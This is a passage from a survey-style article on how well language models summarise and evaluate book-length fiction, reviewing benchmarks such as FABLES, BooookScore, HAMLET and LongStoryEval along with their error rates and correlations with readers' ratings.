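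Supporters reply that copies of the same model don't compete for promotion, and that once a routine has been worked out, every copy can follow it. These are fair points about offices, but they don't help much with novels. Even if all 222 copies that summarise the chunks have the same goal, those working on earlier chapters don't have the text of chapter 31, where the drowned sister telephones.

Sending questions back down the tree seems more promising. A judge who reads about the telephone call and is suspicious enough could ask whether the sister had died earlier, which would recover a fact the summaries had dropped. Questions would help less with a resentment that builds up over thirty small remarks, because a copy that has read one chapter can report only the remarks in that chapter.

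### Once models could read whole books

Later researchers kept the tree but no longer needed to train a model for it, since newer models could summarise from instructions alone. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compared the tree with a single reading on 194 recent books, averaging 133,000 tokens. Ou and Lapata used Llama 3.1, whose window holds 128,000 tokens, and measured how well the facts in each summary matched those in an expert's summary. With the larger Llama model, the single reading scored 35.2 out of 100 and the tree scored 42.2. The comparison was slightly unfair to the single reading, because Ou and Lapata had to truncate any book that didn't fit in the window.

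Ou and Lapata raised the tree's score to 45.6 by adding important sentences from the book whenever the model merged summaries. Wu and colleagues had wanted to do something similar in 2021, by having labellers consult the original text when a summary confused them, but their models' context windows were too small. The summaries were still necessary. When Ou and Lapata replaced them with sentences from the book, the score dropped to 23.5, partly because the sentences often described one event at length and left no room for others.

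Models with larger context windows can summarise a whole book without the tree. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics and compared their summaries with ones the same models wrote from memory. The judge models usually found the full-text summaries more complete. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words, some combinations of writer and judge strongly favoured the summaries from memory. The judges had only the two summaries, not the book, so they could have counted an invented event as extra detail. Still, a model that summarises a classic better from memory than from the text may do badly on a new manuscript, which it can't remember.

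Models, including some small ones, now routinely read a whole novel in one go. For *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models summarised 150 novels of up to 488,000 tokens. Trees of summaries and chapter summaries are now also used to guide search programs. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) summarises the summaries of a story's chunks to give the search an overview of the plot. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) uses chapter recaps to search novels of over 200,000 tokens. The recaps helped it score slightly higher than an ordinary search on questions about the whole book. It scored lower than leading models that read the full text, although those models answered questions about a different set of books.

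There is now little reason for a judge model to use the 2021 tree. For a 100,000-word book, the tree's 245 prompts could total 500,000 tokens, which would cost $4 at $8 per million tokens. A single reading of the book costs $1.07, and the input includes the full text.

A human judge still needs help with a long book, but the help now available is much better. A model that has read the entire book can write the summary, answer questions and quote the relevant passages. The judge then has to decide whether to trust the model's answers, which is one reason researchers have also tried having two models debate in front of a human judge. It would also make sense for the judge to read a few chapters in full and compare them with the summary, since omissions are easiest to notice after reading the original.

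## What book summaries leave out or get wrong

Even a good summary contains very little of a novel. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five models summarise 26 books, most of them new. The books averaged 121,000 tokens and the summaries 594, or one token for every 204 in the book.

A judge who has only the summary can't know most of the details, and may not learn why things happen or how much of the book each part takes up. Some of what the judge reads will also be false. Researchers have measured all of these problems to some extent. The judge also can't tell how the book is written or whether the summariser has fixed the book's mistakes, but none of the studies in this section measured those two losses directly.

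### Details

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured how much detail survives. Their test is called HAMLET, an acronym unrelated to the play. It uses 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens, most of them published after January 2025, and works as follows:

1. A program cuts each novel into chunks of 4,000 tokens.
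2. GPT-4o arranges the important facts in each chunk in a tree with three levels: a main point (the root), supporting points (branches) and specific details (leaves). It makes one tree about events and another about their meaning.
3. GPT-4o removes facts that are unsupported, speculative or trivial, then writes a question for each tree.
4. The model under test receives the whole novel and one question, and writes a summary that answers it.
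5. GPT-4o counts how many facts from each level of the tree appear in the summary.

For the chapter in which the lighthouse keeper loses his hand, the root might be his growing dependence on other people, a branch the amputation, and a leaf the fact that it was his left hand. The table shows the range of recall, the share of facts that made it into the summaries, for six models from 2024:

| Level | Facts about meaning | Facts about events |
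|---|---|---|
| Main points | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting points | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

The models missed most of the details even though the question told them what to look for. Their recall was also up to ten percentage points lower for details in the middle of a novel than for those at the beginning or end. Longer answers didn't contain noticeably more of the facts.

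Whether leaving out a detail is a failure depends on what the reader needs. Someone who asks why the keeper depends on others may not need to know which hand he lost, but an editor checking for contradictions does, and most summaries won't include it.

A summary of the whole novel must leave out far more. The trees contain 22,333 facts, or about 1,400 per novel, although the two kinds of tree probably share some facts. The summaries in *FABLES* contained about 24 claims each. If every claim covered one fact, a summary would include less than 2% of the roughly 1,400 facts. This fits Yang and Jin's finding that chapter averaging assesses details better than summary-based judging does.

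Three graduate students checked HAMLET's automatic steps. They agreed with about 96% of the filter's decisions on a sample of 1,185 facts, and found 98.2% of the questions answerable from the chunk. They also agreed with GPT-4o 98.1% of the time about whether a fact appeared in a summary. Crowd workers reached only 86.8% on that task, so the automatic count seems reliable.

For *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. These readers complained about omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They most often complained about missing events (33% to 65% of summaries, depending on the model), followed by missing details (17% to 38%). Complaints about missing characters, relationships and themes were less common. The readers commented without a checklist, so the true figures are probably higher.

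An omission in a summary can look like a flaw in the novel. In *Divine Rivals*, Iris exchanges letters with a mysterious man called Carver, who turns out to be her rival Roman. GPT-4-Turbo's summary mentions both Carver and Roman but leaves out that they are the same person. A judge who read only this summary could reasonably criticise the novelist for leaving the mystery unresolved.

*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries by how well a model could use them to answer questions about the book. GPT-4o-mini recorded how the characters, events and ideas in 30 books were related, and turned the most important relationships into questions. For each of 14 genres, such as romance or mystery, a model then wrote a summary of up to 300 tokens about that aspect of the book. Using a separate prompt, a model answered five questions from the summary. The score measures how many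 words each answer shares with the expected one, not the percentage of correct answers.

With the best method, the score fell from 25.7 for books under 20,000 words to 20.5 for those over 200,000. Some decline was inevitable, because 300 tokens have to cover at least ten times as much text. A simple program that searched the book for relevant passages scored 22.1 on the shortest books and 20.6 on the longest, where it did about as well as the best method.

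These differences are small, and Miyazato and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human judgments. The questions are also more likely to cover what the book repeats. Each time a relationship comes up, GPT-4o-mini gives it up to 10 points for importance, and only relationships with a total of at least 10 points can become questions. A clue that appears once can therefore become a question only if it gets all 10 points.

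### Reasons and connections

A plot can seem arbitrary when a summary leaves out the reasons for events. In one of GPT-4's summaries, a man called Proctor asks Callista about an investigation, but nothing explains why she would know anything about it.

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) counted such gaps in GPT-4's summaries of 100 new books averaging 190,000 tokens. GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at the time, so it summarized the books in chunks, using two methods. The first was hierarchical merging, which builds a tree of summaries as OpenAI had done, but with instructions instead of training. The second was incremental updating, in which the model keeps a single summary, revises it after each chunk and shortens it when it gets too long.

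Updating gives the model a helpful summary of earlier events when it reads a new chunk. But it also makes the task harder, because at every step the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary.

Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries but not the books. They marked every passage that confused them and wrote down the question it raised. Chang and colleagues then sorted the 1,193 marked passages into eight types of error:

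| Error | What is wrong | Updating, per 100 sentences | Merging, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks an explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | Important details of an event are missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The time or perspective changes abruptly | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
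| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The wording is ungrammatical or ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Updating produced about 22 errors per 100 sentences, and merging produced about 13. When the proofreaders checked each other's work, they agreed that 79.7% of the marked passages were confusing.

The proofreaders didn't always prefer the more coherent summary. When they compared pairs of summaries, they preferred the level of detail in those made by updating 83% of the time, and in those made by merging only 11%. They preferred merging for structure (59% to 35%) and, by a smaller margin, overall (54% to 44%). For a judge who wants to know what happens in a book, a less coherent summary with more detail may be the better choice.

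To test more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the eight errors one sentence at a time. The resulting measure, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences without an error. The proofreaders accepted 78.2% of the passages that GPT-4 marked, nearly the same share as for passages marked by humans.

| Claude 2's method | Chunks of 2,048 tokens | Chunks of 88,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
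| Merging | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Updating | 78.6 | 90.9 |

An average-length book takes 93 steps to summarize in small chunks but only three in large ones. With large chunks, updating produced summaries as coherent as those from merging, which suggests that the constant rewriting had caused most of the incoherence. Now that models can read whole books, the choice between the two methods mostly no longer matters.

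The proofreaders could notice a missing reason only if the summary included the event it explained. If both were missing, the summary still read well. They also could not tell when a reason was wrong. In one *FABLES* summary, a man becomes a murder suspect because the killings were so meticulous, but in the book he becomes a suspect because he had abused his girlfriend. A judge relying on this summary would have the wrong reason for the suspicion and might find the detective's reasoning weak.

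### False statements

To find errors like this one, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers compared each claim with the book, explained their verdict and quoted evidence where they could. Each reader earned $200 for checking five summaries of a book, which took about eleven hours.

| Model | True to the book | Partly true | False | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
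| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Even the best model got about two claims per summary at least partly wrong. Its figures exclude two books whose partial summaries it refused to merge because, in each case, one of those summaries described only a table of contents or similar material. A second reader agreed with the first on 91.3% of a sample of 115 claims.

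Of the 205 false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship, 32% an event and 11% a cause or effect. About half took some reasoning to disprove. For example, in one summary, two people bond over shared experiences. No single sentence in the novel contradicts this, but the man comes from a wealthy family and the woman's life has been nothing like his.

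Such claims are hard for automatic checkers. Kim and colleagues tried several on seven of the books, with 654 true claims and 69 false ones. The table gives their F1 scores for finding the false claims, which fall with both missed errors and false alarms:

| Checker | Text it received | F1 for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 17% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Five passages found by a search program | 25% |
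| GPT-4-Turbo | The readers' quotations | 26% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | The whole book | 39% |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 58% |

The readers' quotations helped the checker surprisingly little. They were often too short to make sense to anyone who hadn't read the book, and referred to characters only as "he" or "she". Giving the checker the whole book worked better but was expensive, because it had to process the book again for every claim. Checking a claim this way with Claude 3 Opus cost about $1.48, compared with about $1.65 for the human readers.

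HAMLET offers a cheaper way to check facts, because each question comes from a known chunk. When GPT-4o received only that chunk, it agreed with the experts on 91.6% of the sentences it checked, compared with 52.9% for an earlier method that gave it the full text. A short passage is therefore very useful if it is the right one, but the search program in *FABLES* often failed to find it.

But the chunk can also be too narrow, because a true statement from another chapter would count as unsupported. This probably explains much of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only 53% to 55% of its sentences rated accurate in HAMLET, and the older Claude 3 Opus, which scored far higher in *FABLES*.

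Newer models are better at checking summaries but still make many mistakes. *LongNovel* (2026) gives models a stretch of a novel and a summary, and tests whether they can tell if the summary contains false information. Half of the 600 summaries do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, the longest tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 83% of the time, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no worse at this length than at 16,000 tokens. Only 100 of the summaries were for texts this long, so each of these three percentages could be off by eight or nine points.

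These scores can't be compared directly with those from *FABLES*. Models created many of the errors by rewriting accurate human summaries to include one to three kinds of false information, and these errors may be easier to spot than a subtle misreading. Checkers also rejected accurate summaries for using different words from the novel or leaving out minor information.

False alarms like these make it risky to check a summary in small pieces. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of accurate segments and every segment has to pass, an entirely accurate summary with 20 segments has a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰). In *LongNovel*, checking segment by segment reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on texts of 64,000 tokens from 68% to 51%, although it slightly helped GPT-5.2, which makes fewer mistakes per segment.

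There is less evidence on whether newer models also write fewer false statements. *Attention Flows* used a model to match each summary sentence with the chapters it describes. When the nine summarising models had the full novel, about 5% of their sentences matched no chapter, compared with 9% in human summaries, which often add background such as the year a story is set. The models therefore seem to invent material outright only rarely, but a sentence that gives a character the wrong motive would still match the right chapter.

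### Emphasis

Summaries change how much space each event gets. Five slow chapters about a sea voyage may become half a sentence, while a two-page murder gets a paragraph. A judge can't assess a novel's pacing from a summary, even if a human wrote it and every statement in it is true. The Wikipedia summaries in *Attention Flows* skip 22% of the chapters.

By this measure, the best models now cover a book about as well as people do. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, while the smallest models skipped about 45%. These averages even include summaries the models wrote without seeing the text. But a chapter counts as covered if the summary gives it a single sentence, so the figures don't show whether the summary included what mattered in that chapter.

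Models give too much space to endings. In *FABLES*, readers complained about this for at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries. When Claude 2 summarised a novel about several generations of a family for *BooookScore*, using large chunks, it left out the entire first generation.

The newer models in *Attention Flows* also put more weight on the ending than human summaries do, though the difference is smaller than this suggests. On a scale from 0 (the first chapter) to 1 (the last), the average sentence in a human summary describes position 0.54. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average is 0.57, which is about one chapter later in a 32-chapter novel. Oddly, models put more weight on the ending when they had the book's text than when they had only its title.

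Some models in *FABLES* summarised the acknowledgements. Mixtral's account of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author thanking her agents, editors and cover designer. Another summary dwelt on the digital age, although the story isn't set in the modern world, because the book's last pages listed the author's social media accounts. For every model except Claude 3 Opus, such material affected 19% to 35% of summaries. An editor can prevent this by deleting everything but the story before asking for a summary.

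### Style and hidden faults

A summary replaces the author's sentences with the summarising model's. It may describe the prose as lyrical, but a judge who repeats this is passing on the model's opinion. Yang and Jin therefore gave their judge a few extracts from each book.

Claims about style are also hard to check. One *FABLES* reader pointed out that the proper citation for such a claim would be the whole book. Some of these claims are wrong. For example, one summary described a novel as non-linear and full of flashbacks, but a reader found it largely linear.

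Summaries can also lose a book's structure. One of the novels moves back and forth between three stories, but GPT-4-Turbo's summary presented them one after another. The reader who noticed this still considered it a good summary, and it was probably easier to follow. But a judge who relied on it couldn't tell whether the jumps between the stories worked, or even that there were any.

The same tidying can hide a book's mistakes. If a summary says only that the one-handed lighthouse keeper "clings to the railing", it leaves out the contradiction, but every claim in it would pass a check like the one in *FABLES*. BooookScore would score it higher than a summary that reported the contradiction, which would lose points for inconsistency.

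A summary can also make a book seem more confused than it is. In one of GPT-4's summaries, Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, who is apparently their mother. A judge can't tell from the summary whether the confusion comes from the author, the characters or GPT-4.

The studies here compared summaries with unaltered books, so they can't show how often a summariser repairs a book's faults and so hides them from the reader. Researchers could measure this with a method that Wan and Chen used to test their judge. They would plant contradictions in a novel, have a model summarise it, and count how many a reader of the summary could still find.

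### Books that the model already knows

A model can write a decent summary of a famous novel without reading it. The models in *Attention Flows* covered 58% of the chapters on average when given only the title and author, compared with 73% when they had the text. A test on famous books therefore partly measures what the model remembers.

Fu and colleagues found that models sometimes summarised classics, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Ulysses*, more completely from memory than from the text. For each book, judge models compared five summaries written from memory with five written from the text, in all 25 possible pairs. A book's score could range from −25, if the summary from the text was more complete in every pair, to 25, if the summary from memory always was. Most books scored below zero, but *Ulysses* usually scored above it.

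Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* and Shakespeare's *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25. Fu and colleagues found that some of the summaries it wrote from the text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, possibly because the work has so many sections and the model went through them one by one.

Even the summaries written from the text may draw partly on what the models already knew. Fu and colleagues told the models to ignore that knowledge, but there is no way to confirm that a model did so.

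The same problem affects *BookAsSumQA*, which uses out-of-copyright books from the BookSum collection. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete several of BookSum's human-written summaries from their opening words. As Miyazato and colleagues acknowledge, a model may therefore answer a question correctly even if the summary doesn't contain the answer. Asking the same questions without any summary would show how often this happens.

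*BooookScore*, *FABLES* and HAMLET mostly avoid the problem by using new books, so their results are a better guide to how a model will handle an unpublished manuscript. But *FABLES* includes *Fourth Wing* and *Yellowface*, both published in May 2023, and models trained since then have probably seen plenty of reviews and plot summaries of them. Before using a book in a test, researchers should ask the model to summarise it from the title alone, and choose another book if it can.

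## Four ways of scoring 600 published novels

Yang and Jin tried whole-document scoring, chapter averaging, running evaluation and summary-based judging on the same collection of novels, LongStoryEval. None of the four agreed well with readers' ratings. Giving the judge the entire book worked worst, although this method was tested on only some of the books.

### The novels and their ratings

The 600 novels came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Goodreads supplied an average rating for each, from 1 to 5 stars, and about 340,000 written reviews in total. Yang and Jin set aside 150 novels for testing and used the other 450 to train their own judge.

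They also used the reviews to decide what a judge should look for. Readers had mentioned over 1,000 aspects, from pacing to magic systems, and Yang and Jin grouped the most common ones under eight headings: plot, characters, writing, world-building, themes, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book delivers what its genre and premise promise.

The test books range from 58,000 words (Percival Everett's *James*) to 309,000 (Caroline Peckham's *Restless Stars*). Their ratings vary much less, from 2.90 to 4.62, with half between 3.60 and 4.06. A judge therefore gets many pairs wrong over differences that hardly matter, such as ranking a novel rated 3.92 above one rated 3.93.

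### What the judge receives and returns

In all four methods, the judge gets the book's title, genres and premise. It writes a review of each of the eight aspects, covering strengths and weaknesses, and scores each from 0 to 100. It then adds an overall assessment and an overall score. The methods differ in the rest of the input and in how they arrive at the book's final score:

| Method | Text the judge receives | The book's score |
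|---|---|---|
| Whole-document scoring | The full novel | The judge's overall score |
| Chapter averaging | One chapter and a plot summary of the earlier ones | The mean of the chapter scores |
| Running evaluation | One chapter, a summary of the earlier ones, and the judge's previous reviews and scores | The score after the last chapter |
| Summary-based judging | A plot summary, descriptions of the characters and a few extracts | The judge's overall score |

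The plot summary is limited to 1,000 words, however long the book is. That is one word of summary for every 58 in *James* and every 309 in *Restless Stars*.

Five rounds of judging the 150 test books with GPT-4o cost $94 with summaries, $416 with chapter averaging and $499 with running evaluation. Summaries are cheapest because the judge can reuse them. (Yang and Jin also give token counts, but these can't be complete. They list 11.5 million input tokens for five rounds of chapter averaging, and the test books alone contain about 15 million words.)

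### Agreement with readers

The table gives the Kendall correlation between each judge's overall scores and the readers' average ratings. Yang and Jin multiply these figures by 100, so 0.152 appears in their paper as 15.2.

| Judge | Whole novel (some books only) | Chapter averaging | Running evaluation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.055 | 0.152 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.048 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
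| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | – | 0.138 | 0.099 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | – | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | – | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

All of these results are low. If there are no ties, the best one, 0.152, means the judge put 57.6% of the pairs of books in the right order. With 150 books, random guessing would score between −0.11 and 0.11 about 95% of the time. Seven of the 18 results for chapter averaging, running evaluation and summaries fall inside that range, and GPT-4o's running evaluation is at its edge.

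The gap between chapter averaging and summaries is too small to mean much. Chapter averaging leads by 0.018 with GPT-4o and by 0.007 with DeepSeek-V2.5, but trails by 0.008 with Llama 3.1-8B. The prompt's wording made a bigger difference. When Yang and Jin removed the definitions of the eight aspects from the summary-based prompt, DeepSeek-V2.5's correlation fell from 0.144 to 0.104.

Chapter averaging may also have an advantage because it averages more scores, which cancels more of the random variation between them. Over five rounds, a novel with 40 chapters gets 200 chapter scores, while the summary-based judge produces five scores for the whole book. One could separate this effect from that of reading the full text by having the summary-based judge score each book 200 times, which would take little compute because its inputs are so short.

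Whole-document scoring was tested on fewer books, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 could only judge novels that fit into 128,000 tokens. Going by word counts, that was probably 80 to 100 of the 150. The table compares their results with those of the other methods on all 150 books, so part of the gap may come from the choice of books. With 90 books, guessing would usually produce a correlation between −0.14 and 0.14, and both models' results are well inside that range.

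Yang and Jin add that the reviews from these readings were generic, even when the model had to summarise the book first. Newer models can have trouble with long inputs too. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions about stories correctly when given only the relevant chapters, and did far worse when given every chapter so far, a median of 80,000 tokens.

### Why running evaluation did worse

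Running evaluation scored below both chapter averaging and summaries with all six judges. These results aren't independent, because every judge scored the same books.

Yang and Jin think the task is too complicated for some models, because the judge has to understand a new chapter and also work out how it should change an existing review. Their results fit this explanation. Compared with chapter averaging, the two weakest models, Llama 3.1-8B and Mixtral, lost about half of their correlation, while the other four lost about a quarter.

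Small inconsistencies also build up over dozens of revisions. If a judge's review of the early chapters was favorable, it stayed favorable even when later chapters had problems, and unfavorable reviews lasted just as long. This defeats the purpose of revising the review after each chapter.

Having the judge take notes on each chapter and score only at the end might help. Yang and Jin tried something similar by giving the summary-based judge a separate summary of every chapter. GPT-4o's correlation was then 0.149, almost the same as with chapter averaging.

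### Why cheaper summaries hardly mattered

GPT-4o wrote the summaries for the main experiment. Yang and Jin then had the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini write them instead:

| Input to the judge | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-V2.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of every chapter, by GPT-4o | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| Summary of the book, by GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| Summary of the book, by GPT-4o-mini | 0.101 | 0.108 |

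Yang and Jin don't consider the decline significant and recommend the cheaper summaries. With them, GPT-4o puts 55.1% of pairs in the right order, down from 56.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, as did DeepSeek-V2.5. The drop in accuracy was small partly because the judges were only slightly better than guessing to begin with. A judge that agreed well with readers might lose much more accuracy from a poor summary.

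The judges may also rely on broad features, such as the premise and the general shape of the plot, which even a mediocre summary preserves. Something similar happens with academic papers. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared models' scores for 58 information science articles with scores from the authors' own department. ChatGPT's scores correlated moderately with the department's whether it read the full article or only the abstract. Reading the full text tended to raise its scores but didn't improve the agreement, as it should have if ChatGPT had been checking the methods and the evidence.

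### Do summaries hide the quality of the prose?

It seems obvious that a judge who reads a summary and a few extracts will be worse at assessing prose than one who reads every chapter. The correlations for the "writing" score support this only weakly:

| Judge | Writing score, chapter averaging | Writing score, summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.070 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.072 | 0.054 |
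| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.023 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.014 | 0.049 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.025 | 0.071 |

The correlation is lower with summaries for four judges and higher for two. The drop is clearest for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, the two best judges overall, but guessing could produce any of the figures in the table.

A more serious problem is that these figures don't measure how well the judge assesses prose. Goodreads readers give a book one overall rating rather than a rating for each of the eight aspects, so Yang and Jin had to compare every aspect score with that overall rating. If readers gave five stars to clumsily written thrillers, even a judge that assessed prose perfectly would produce writing scores with a near-zero correlation with the ratings.

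Yang and Jin take the low figures as evidence about readers, suggesting that writing and world-building affect ratings least because most of the novels are about equally good at them. This may be true, but the figures would also be low if readers cared deeply about prose and the judges couldn't recognise when it was good.

The writing score seems to partly reflect the judge's general impression of the book. When GPT-4o got a summary of every chapter instead of one summary of the book, the correlation for writing rose from 0.045 to 0.083, even though neither kind of summary contains the author's sentences.

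Yang and Jin also estimated readers' opinions of each aspect by averaging the ratings from reviews that mentioned it. They treat these estimates as only a rough guide, since someone who loved the prose and hated the ending still gave a single rating. A direct test would need readers who rate prose separately. Alternatively, researchers could keep the plot summary the same, replace the extracts with badly written versions, and see whether the writing score drops while the plot score does not change.

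### NovelCritique, a judge trained on reviews

By far the best result came from a small model that Yang and Jin trained themselves. NovelCritique is based on Llama 3.1-8B, which had a correlation of 0.124 when it judged from summaries. After training on reviews of the other 450 books, it reached 0.277 on the test books, which means that it ordered about 64% of the pairs correctly. The training data took four steps to prepare:

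1. A language model sorted each review's opinions under the eight headings, kept the reader's tone and first-person voice, and added a short overall assessment. In a sample, 96% of the results were accurate.
2. Yang and Jin removed some reviews so that the mix of star ratings among a book's reviews matched the mix among all its ratings.
3. They adjusted each reader's star rating for how strict or generous that reader usually is.
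4. They paired each review with the book's title, genres, premise, summary and extracts. From these, NovelCritique learned to produce the reader's comments and the adjusted rating.

This left 176,000 reviews. The second step was necessary because people with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews. On average, 31% of one-star ratings came with a written review, compared with 17% of three-star ratings. If a book had 100 of each, it would have 31 one-star reviews and 17 three-star ones, and a model trained on them would overestimate how many readers disliked the book relative to how many were lukewarm. Keeping only 17 of the one-star reviews restores the balance.

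The third step uses this formula:

adjusted rating = (rating − reader's average) / reader's standard deviation × site's standard deviation + site's average

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread. Suppose the site's average is 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.9. A strict reader, who averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, gives a novel four stars, so the adjusted rating is 4.8. A generous reader, who averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, also gives it four stars. Four stars is low for this reader, so the adjusted rating is 3.0.

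This adjustment can go wrong when a reader's high average comes from choosing books well. Someone who reads only favourite authors may love nearly everything, but the formula treats their high ratings as generosity. Still, Yang and Jin found that the sorting, the filtering and the adjustment all improved NovelCritique's results. They applied the adjustment only in training, and compared NovelCritique's scores on the test books with the unadjusted Goodreads averages.

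### Did it learn quality or readers' habits?

NovelCritique predicted Goodreads ratings for books it hadn't trained on. An editor would also want to know whether it recognises good novels or has only learned which kinds of book Goodreads users rate highly.

Genre alone partly predicts a novel's rating. The 20 test books tagged as historical fiction have an average rating of 3.99, and the ten tagged as horror average 3.63. Ranking every historical novel above every horror novel would correctly order 151 of the 200 pairs with one book from each genre, or 75.5%. The ratings of these two genres are unusually far apart, so genre would help much less across the whole test set. But NovelCritique could still have learned to use it, because it receives each book's genres and was trained on reader ratings of 450 books.

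Series cause a similar problem. J. D. Robb's *Random in Death*, rated 4.47, belongs to a series of more than fifty novels. People who disliked the early ones have mostly stopped reading the series, so the remaining readers are fans. A premise that mentions a familiar detective could be enough to predict a high rating.

NovelCritique's comments also suggest imitation. Readers rated Melissa Marr's *Remedial Magic* only 2.90 out of 5. NovelCritique gave it between 2.5 and 3.5 for three aspects, closer to the readers than the untrained Llama 3.1-8B, which gave 3.5 to 4.0. But its comments also called the story "overly long and repetitive", although its input was only a summary and a few extracts, and the novel, at about 88,000 words, is shorter than the average test book. People tend to describe novels they didn't enjoy this way.

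Its aspect scores are hard to tell apart, too. Seven of the eight correlate with the overall rating at between 0.21 and 0.28, including writing at 0.24. Since the reviews contained no aspect ratings, NovelCritique scores writing by generating comments on it, summarizing them and predicting an overall rating. That score may depend more on whether readers would like the book than on its sentences.

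A simple check would be to give NovelCritique only the title, genres and premise. If its correlation stayed near 0.277, the rest of its input would be adding little. Testing it on ratings from people with different habits, such as editors choosing between manuscripts, would also be useful.

Training on human ratings doesn't always help. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts NovelCritique with work by Deering and Penn (2025), who found no advantage in training a model on human ratings of stories.

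### Two novels with the same average

Chapter averaging did about as well as any method that needed no training, but it ignores the order of the chapters. Suppose two novels have 20 chapters each, and the judge scores every chapter from 0 to 100:

| Novel | Chapters 1 to 15 | Chapters 16 to 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 each | 70 each | 70 |
| B | 80 each | 40 each | 70 |

Novel A is decent throughout. Novel B is very good until its plot falls apart in the last quarter, and most people who finish it will probably feel cheated. Both get 70. A novel with five dreadful chapters followed by 15 very good ones would also get 70, although many readers would never reach the good part.

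Running evaluation should catch the collapse in novel B, but the judges are slow to revise their earlier assessments, so the novel would probably keep much of the credit from its first 15 chapters. A summary might reveal a disappointing ending but not a decline in the prose.

The simplest remedy is to report the average for the last quarter of the book next to the overall average. Here that would be 70 for novel A and 40 for novel B, and it requires no extra scoring because the chapter scores already exist. Data like Yang and Jin's could show how much weight the ending deserves. One could score the chapters of their 450 training books and see whether the last quarter predicts readers' ratings better than the first.

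Such declines are common in fiction by language models. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, had eight annotators mark well and badly written passages in 500 stories. In the stories by GPT-4o and a smaller model, the good passages were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, while human-written stories stayed good throughout. The models' stories declined partly because later parts repeated earlier ones. The English stories had at most 12,000 words, and both models are old.

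Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, found a related decline at book length. They trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, to plan a novel and then write it chapter by chapter. For 360 story requests, they scored each chapter against its plan on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the scores to percentages. Chapter 1 scored 73.1%, chapter 2 65.4%, and the last chapter they evaluated 50.8%. The decline was uneven, and some later chapters scored as low as 37.2%.

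The model plans chapter 1 directly from the book's outline and writes it before planning the others, so chapter 1 stays closer to that outline. This explains part of the first drop in scores, but not why they continue to fall after chapter 2.

A chapter can depart from its plan and still be good, so these figures don't prove that the writing got worse. But they show that judging such a system by its openings can be misleading. Zierstek and colleagues report that their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of their measures of writing quality and Claude Opus 4.8 on four, but all seven measures use only the first chapter, and mostly its first twelve paragraphs. Very long outputs eventually got stuck repeating themselves, so the model couldn't reliably finish a book at the full length it was trained for.

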